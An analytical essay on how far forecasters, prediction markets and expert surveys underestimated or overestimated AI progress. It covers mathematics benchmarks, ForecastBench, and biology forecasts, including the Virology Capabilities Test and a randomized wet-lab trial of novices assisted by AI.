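For years, forecasters had been estimating the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. By February 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had recorded their own probabilities after publicly disagreeing about the pace of AI progress. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on their disagreement.

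| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| By February 2022 | Yudkowsky | More than 16% |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% |
| June to October 2022 | Domain experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| 12 July 2025 | Traders on Manifold | 45% |

The exact conditions differed, but everyone in the table gave gold less than a 50% chance. The early forecasts look worst, but they were made three or more years ahead. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, and later called the first guess "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He did not think this explained most of the final error, however. Public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th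 percentile of what he expected.

Manifold's 45% price when the contest was already under way is harder to criticise, because it was close to even odds. It had fallen during the year from around 85%. Traders also had to guess whether any company would attempt the problems under contest rules and publish the result, so someone could believe AI was capable of gold and still hesitate to bet on it.

The choice of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, the same models might have won silver, and the sceptical forecasts would have looked accurate. Christiano had expected that if he lost, it would most likely be because the year had an easy threshold and problems that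 suited AI. He estimated that 10% to 20% of years would meet those conditions.

The next milestone was a perfect score. In February 2026 Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI* gave this a probability of about 63% to 68%. One commenter argued that this probability might be slightly high because Google's system had scored only 28 in 2025, but 28 was the 2024 score. In July a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The forecast had put the chance of this above 50%, so the result is not a sign of bias.

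### Metaculus: too slow on tests, too fast on hardware and papers

The largest direct check for directional bias uses a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto sorted these into four kinds and checked where each outcome fell within the range of values that Metaculus had predicted.

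| Kind of question | Example | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Best result on a test of language or images | Too slow |
| Computing power | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Too fast |
| Publications | New papers in a branch of machine learning | Too fast |
| Economic indicators | Stock-market value of technology companies | Slightly too fast, but consistent with no bias |

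In Prieto's post, the 95% confidence interval for test scores did not overlap with those for computing power or publications, and it overlapped only slightly with the one for economic indicators. In a regression, test scores differed from each of the other kinds of question, with every p-value below 0.01. The difference between the kinds of question is therefore fairly secure, but the post does not report the size of the errors, so nobody can turn its results into a correction such as "add ten points to every forecast".

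Prieto was wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Prieto told readers that the biggest misses on computing power came from a spike in the price of graphics chips, which pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners probably explain. AI Digest's survey is also evidence against a lag in real-world effects, since its respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by more than they underestimated most test scores.

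Overall accuracy was poor. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, spreading probability evenly over the range scores zero, and higher scores are better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. But Prieto found no sign that longer horizons made the AI forecasts less accurate, so AI may be a hard subject to forecast.

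Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated AI progress on tests, but expected that its users had learned from this. Metaculus then opened a question on whether it would keep underestimating test scores, and warned that forecasters might overreact to Prieto's findings and start to overestimate progress.

### Few newer scores

Other analyses of Metaculus do not show a lasting bias. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 64 AI questions in 2021. It scored each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer could become obvious. Prieto summarises the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The 34 resolved questions in a separate Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no detectable bias, but they were too few to check each kind of question. *Exploring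 Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which measured accuracy rather than bias, covered 152 questions in 2023 and found the forecasts useful but imperfect.

There seems to be no comparable analysis of more recent AI questions on Metaculus, Manifold, or the real-money betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still relies on Steinhardt's results from 2021 to 2023 when it discusses errors in forecasts of AI test results. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of how accurate each type of forecaster is.

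Recent research on these websites has mostly been about other questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares how well AI systems and professional forecasters predict events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines prices on Kalshi and Polymarket and finds that their reliability depends on the subject, the time left until resolution and the size of the trades. Its most stable finding is that prices on political events are too close to 50%. This may not hold for AI, where the Hypermind forecasters had the opposite problem and were far too sure that scores would stay low.

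### What prizes and averaging can fix

Prizes encourage effort, and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities discourages people from exaggerating. Weak incentives may explain part of Hypermind's failure. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or around $20 per person for each year's forecast. The website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who faced no such limit. Their forecast was still too slow despite the better pay, because the 50.3% that AI reached in 2022 was already around their 75th percentile for 2026.

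Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose a shared error lowers every forecast by 20 points, and individual forecasts also scatter independently around that level with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging 80 forecasts reduces the scatter to 15 ÷ √80, or about 1.7 points. The average is still about 20 points too low, but it looks much more certain than a single forecast.

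AI forecasters can easily make the same mistake, since they read the same results and see the same hard problems. Discussion can correct some of these errors. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They raised it in the later round, after taking Minerva into account.

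Discussion can also spread an error. The experts' initial forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters', but they lowered them substantially after talking to the superforecasters. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence article found this in the tournament's full report. Both groups ended up between about $100 million and $180 million. Cotra, who co-wrote the article in 2023, expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

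Incentives also depend on having an outcome to score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Forecasting dangerous capabilities has a milder version of this problem, since a tournament can reward someone for predicting a test score but not for correctly judging whether the score matters.

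Traders earn money by predicting how a question will resolve, which may not match what AI can do, even when the outcome seems obvious. On Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one trader noted before the 2025 contest that real-money markets gave gold a chance of about 30%, compared with Manifold's 70%. Another suggested that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. Polymarket's rules, which Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces, tied the outcome to two outside prizes for AI mathematics. The last trades there valued a "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, despite Google's and OpenAI's gold-level scores, so someone who had foreseen those scores and bought "yes" would have lost nearly everything they staked.

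## Panels and surveys of AI experts

In the 2022 tournament, experts underestimated AI's test scores by less than superforecasters did. Two other projects collect experts' forecasts on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same panel about once a month since June 2025, and AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who have published AI papers four times since 2016. Most of the questions in both projects are still open, but AI has already reached several milestones years or decades earlier than the experts expected.

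### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, known as LEAP. In its first three surveys, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The surveys also went to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

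For questions about a quantity, LEAP panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The "median expert" forecast is the median of the experts' 50th percentiles, as in AI Digest's survey. The institute weights the answers to make the panel resemble the experts it first set out to recruit.

The panelists disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. On questions that let panelists express uncertainty, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median forecast can therefore be far too slow even when a sizeable minority of the panel was right.

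### Scores in mathematics and programming

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 are better evidence than those for 2030, because the deadline is close and the best score can only rise. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. AI had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. The gap between 32% and 94% is 3.5 in log-odds, compared with 1.0 for the largest miss on a test in AI Digest's survey, which was on Cybench.

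FrontierMath also changed between the forecast and the outcome. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors can lower scores because a correct solution won't match a wrong answer key, so the update may explain part of the rise to 94%. But the 40% score came before the update and was already above Todd's forecast.

The panel was also too slow on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast scores on the hardest category. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Experts, superforecasters and the public were all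 too slow, because their average forecasts for the end of 2026 were well below Todd's 23%, which was itself below GPT-5.2's score.

The size of that error is less certain because the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. Measured from one problem in 15, the pace ratio is 2.4 in log-odds, but it would have been 1.5 if GPT-5.2 had solved three. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, possibly because the set of problems was different, since the website changes them regularly.

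For the use of AI at work, whether the panel's forecast was too slow or too fast depends on the starting value. Panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, and most expected about 4% by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%, which gives a pace ratio of 1.5. But the economists behind the 2% estimate later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. Starting from 4.1%, AI use grew by only about half a doubling. If panelists had known the revised figure and still forecast a doubling, their forecast would have been too fast.

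### When AI would out-forecast the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

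The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters by July. AI had caught up in May on questions generated automatically from sources such as economic and financial data. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction websites, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

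Cassi's system has drawn level with the superforecasters, but the data do not show which is better. The institute's test for a difference between them gave a p-value of 0.41. The superforecasters have not answered the questions on which AI is now tested, and the statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable each year. Still, a small further improvement in AI before 2028 would be enough to make all three medians too slow.

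Good Judgment, the company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected to the institute's summary of the February results. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replied that many of them expected an early AI win because of how the test works. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where AI benefits from having more data. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one of them might eventually pass the benchmark by luck.

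This correction is fair, because the superforecasters' explanations show that someone can give an early date for a proxy without expecting the ability it is meant to measure to arrive early. Their median was the closest of the three, but this may be because they understood the test better, and they may still have underestimated AI's judgement.

Good Judgment's other argument, that superforecasters still led the best AI on questions from prediction websites, held up for less time. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, written after the scoring scale changed in March 2026, gave the scores as 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Cassi's system had closed the gap by July.

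### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous mathematics problems. Mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked experts in 2025 whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

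In September 2026, AI solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, was also found with AI in November. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

One solution before 2030 would be weak evidence of bias, but the early timing makes it stronger. Spread evenly over the period, the experts' 20% implies about a 5% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, and AI had helped to solve two problems by then. The two results probably shouldn't count as separate surprises, since both reflect the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability. Todd, who had given a 7% chance by December 2027, said he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

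A forecaster who wrongly predicts that a Millennium Prize problem will remain unsolved by a given date can still get a good score if the question is scored by whether the prize has been awarded. The Clay Institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after its publication, and mathematicians must also have generally accepted it. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

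Suppose a question asks whether AI will have solved a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and its rules require the Clay Institute's recognition. It will resolve "no", because even a proof published in late 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028. A forecaster who gave a 7% chance would then have a Brier score of 0.005, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. If AI had produced a proof by the deadline and the question had required only that, the same forecast would have scored 0.86. Even a 2030 deadline might be too early if a journal takes a year or two to publish the proof and mathematicians take longer to accept it.

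Such a rule can only delay a "yes". Forecasters who correctly allow for the delay should give lower probabilities, which may be sensible forecasts of how the question will resolve. But anyone who uses the scores to judge whether people foresaw the capability will underestimate how slow they were. Polymarket's question about the Mathematical Olympiad had the same problem. The date a capability arrives needs to be recorded separately from the date a question resolves.

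### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the results of its latest survey, which took place in December 2024. Earlier surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

Many of the questions in each survey are about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and each respondent answered questions about four of them, which produced around 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. Under this definition, respondents don't have to forecast what companies will choose to do, but the milestones are hard to check because a laboratory may be able to do something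 that nobody has tried.

Respondents give three years for a task, each paired with a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski points out that both steps involve judgement. The resulting dates are therefore less direct than LEAP's medians, which come straight from the panelists' answers.

The 2016 survey has had the longest time to be tested. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander compared its forecasts with what had happened and concluded that they had been about right. Some milestones came earlier than respondents expected, such as writing good high-school essays, which they forecast for 2026 and ChatGPT could do in late 2022. Others came later. Respondents expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019 and robots to fold laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022, but neither happened on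 time.

Outcomes since 2023 make that conclusion hard to defend for mathematics. The 2016 respondents did not expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, until about 2050. They expected it to choose what to prove and produce research worthy of top mathematics journals around 2060. By autumn 2026, AI had clearly passed the first milestone and done much of the second, although people had posed the famous problems it solved. Alexander couldn't have counted these forecasts in 2023 because the predicted dates were still decades away.

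Long-range forecasts of milestones that AI has already reached are necessarily too slow, so they can't show that the 2016 survey was too slow overall. They do show that some of its errors were very large. A 25-year error in the other direction could not have been observed by 2023, because only seven years had passed since the survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. These included building a website that processes payments, writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model, all without human help. AI agents could do the two software tasks by 2026. The forecasts still look reasonable, because an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2028 should often happen earlier.

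Even the December 2024 survey, though, was far too slow on mathematics. According to Todd, its median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey, about 28 years ahead of that date. In the same month as the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on FrontierMath than earlier models.

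LEAP's experts gave a solution a 60% chance by 2040, which is much earlier than the conference authors expected. LEAP's experts spent longer on each question and could win prizes for accuracy. But they also answered around or after the time that AI's gold-level scores at the July 2025 Mathematical Olympiad became public, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from a better survey and how much from newer evidence.

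### Revised dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts also asks when unaided machines will outperform humans at every task. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of this by 2059, only two years earlier than in the 2016 survey. In the 2023 survey, held just over a year later, the date moved to 2047, which the survey's paper describes as a shift of 13 years.

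These forecasts can't be scored yet, but how forecasters revise them gives some evidence about bias. If forecasters make good use of what they know, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise. A single jump towards earlier dates after the release of ChatGPT could be a reasonable reaction to a surprise, but repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest that forecasters adjust too little each time.

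LEAP's panelists have moved the same way, though only modestly. In the spring of 2026 they again forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among those who had also answered in 2025, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Across all participants, 15% raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered them by more than a point.

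### How much the wording matters

In 2023, respondents asked when machines would outperform humans at every task gave 2047 as the date for a 50% chance. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. This 69-year gap is surprising, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every job. The gap is also larger than any change between the surveys.

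Answers to some questions depend less on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods notes that respondents in 2023 answered four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Nobody can check these long-range judgements, so their consistency doesn't show that they are accurate.

One LEAP question asked panelists to predict whether their fellow panelists would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a reader objected, it changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The two claims differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

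Unclear wording is a weaker explanation for the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Panelists forecast a score on a named test and could see earlier results, and hardly anyone could have misread "the highest percentage accuracy" badly enough to explain a 60-point gap.

### Who answers

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, and a reader objected that only 15% of the people contacted had responded. The reader argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. AI Impacts did check for this kind of bias, and the published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Such a check can compare groups by characteristics like seniority or country, but it can't show whether the people who didn't respond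 held different opinions.

LEAP has an even larger gap between the people it approached and the people who took part. Its full lists contained 4,013 experts, of whom 280 completed a survey. The rest of the 339 participants came mostly through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

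These biases would mostly make the surveys' forecasts too fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If so, the researchers who didn't respond would have forecast even slower progress, and their absence can't explain why the surveys were too slow on mathematics. The shortage of company employees could instead make forecasts too slow, because those employees may have seen results that other experts hadn't. Only 57 people took part from a list of 1,640 in industry, so weighting can't fully make up for this shortage.

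### Does expertise reduce the bias?

Experts have usually underestimated AI progress by less than everyone else, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its 2022 tournament. On LEAP, they expected faster progress than the public did on most questions, including FrontierMath, and slightly faster progress than superforecasters did.

But technical knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason. On LEAP, the differences between computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Published AI researchers who answered in December 2024 were among the worst forecasters of AI's progress in mathematics.

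Experts have also lost part of their lead over superforecasters. The superforecasters were more accurate on ForecastBench, and by the spring of 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts on some other questions, including when METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. They may have expected slower progress earlier because they treated AI like most subjects in geopolitics, where things usually change less than people expect. They seem to have since recognized that AI doesn't fit this pattern.

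None of this shows how well experts forecast harm. LEAP includes questions about incidents caused by AI, and one of its 2026 surveys covered security and geopolitics, but its forecasts of harm have not resolved yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys on biology cover a dangerous capability more directly. Experts who underestimated AI's mathematics scores could still overestimate the harm it will cause, because harm also depends on whether people misuse AI and how well others defend against misuse.

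## Biology: forecasts of a test score and of a laboratory trial

In two surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters for forecasts about AI in biology that have since resolved. The median forecast for a written virology test was more than five years too slow. The forecasts for a laboratory trial were too fast, because novices with AI succeeded much less often than most respondents had expected.

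### The Virology Capabilities Test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the median forecast was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then compared AI with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

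The test covers practical laboratory knowledge, and many of its questions ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must select exactly the true ones. Someone guessing at random would average at most 6.25%. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

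The forecast depended on two quantities, the AI's score and the score of a top team of virologists. The researchers measured the teams only after the survey, so part of the error could come from respondents expecting the virologists to do better than they did. The rest is hard to attribute to bad luck in predicting a distant event, because o3, or an early version of it, already existed while respondents were answering.

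This was one of 13 AI capabilities in the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. AI has probably reached a second one, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. But two early arrivals wouldn't show that the forecasts for all 13 were too slow, because capabilities that will arrive on time or late can't have arrived yet. The survey also asked about AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to produce influenza virus, and nothing published since suggests that a date in the 2030s was too late for that.

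The survey's main purpose was to find out how much such capabilities would matter. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched the top team on the test, which it did within months. Experts also thought that safeguards could reverse most of the increase in risk. Their estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

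Nobody can tell yet how accurate these risk estimates are, but the forecasts of the test score were clearly wrong. AI Digest's respondents also seem to have underestimated AI progress in biology at about the same time. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's biological risk rating would rise.

### A trial with 153 novices

A high score on written questions would matter much less if people could not turn the AI's answers into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that tested whether novices could do so. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned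 to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning their group.

The participants worked alone on five tasks, with high-level goals and almost no instructions. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up the "core" sequence, a simplified model of how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic code. The main result was the share of participants who completed all three. Scientists judged whether each sample met the criteria without knowing which group it came from.

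Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median forecasts. The last column divides the share with AI by the share without it.

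| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, but the groups' order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the random samples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

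The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but they expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference. They apparently thought the tasks were easy enough for many beginners to do with a search engine. Their main error was overestimating novices, which is weak evidence about whether they overrated AI.

This forecast was also unusual because respondents did not have to predict how fast AI would improve. Active Site first contacted the institute in August 2025, the month the trial ended, and the models were already available and had done well on the virology test. Respondents misjudged how much those models would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

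### What the numbers can rule out

The trial is strong evidence that the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would still have been only about 0.4%. The forecast for the internet group is more defensible, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

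Whether respondents overestimated uplift depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. They expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, which the trial makes very unlikely, because a rough 95% range for the difference runs from −10 to +7 points. They also expected AI to slightly more than double the success rate, which the trial doesn't rule out, because its 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The two measures give different answers because, when only one beginner in 15 succeeds without help, doubling the rate adds fewer than seven points.

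Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so they were further off than the median forecaster. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the odds by about 2.7, an effect the trial would have had more than a one-in-four chance of missing.

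The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

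People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom 80% with AI succeeded, compared with 63% without. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner.

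Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who gets far in a task has completed all its earlier steps.

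A modest benefit therefore fits the data better than no benefit. Even with a modest benefit, the forecasts for the AI group would still be too fast, by a wide margin for success rates and by an uncertain margin for proportional uplift.

### Why didn't the test score carry over?

The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to put into words. Some of the trial's evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that trained scientists use AI heavily but also get less help from it in the laboratory.

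But the pattern across tasks is almost the reverse of what this explanation predicts. Specialists expected beginners to struggle to grow cells because the work relies on tacit knowledge, yet over half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI gave no visible benefit in assembling DNA, even though part of that task is done at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, investigated this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials for the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method.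 The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, but that rate understates how well they did at the bench, because many failures began with a mistake in planning. Among the 29 who planned well, the success rate was 41%, which is respectable for beginners. It would probably have been lower if everyone had planned well, since those 29 may also have worked more carefully. The AI had often given wrong advice on planning, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models made frequent errors on this task. People with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

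*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial does not settle that. It provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants never had to join their separate tasks into one project. Even so, about 94% of them failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, though people with more time might do better.

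Some of the bad advice was due to the models' age. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a newer model might have prevented some of the failures. But age can't explain why AI did well on tests and poorly in the laboratory, because both results came from the same generation of models. Participants in the trial had access to o3, which matched the top team of virologists.

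The novices may also have used AI badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. People who used AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the explanation. The people who struggled most may have asked for the most help, and the estimated effect of heavier use was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit.

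In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out that a trial measures the model and its user together, so it may understate what the model could do for someone more skilled. Companies may also take months to build tools that make a new model easier to use. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

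The tasks were also hard. Completing the core sequence required success at all three stages, so the main result misses a benefit at one stage if the person fails at another. With success rates this close to zero, one or two people can change which group comes out ahead. This floor effect explains why the main result shows so little difference even though the separate steps look better for AI. It doesn't explain why the 27% forecast was so far above the outcome, except that forecasters underestimated how hard the work was.

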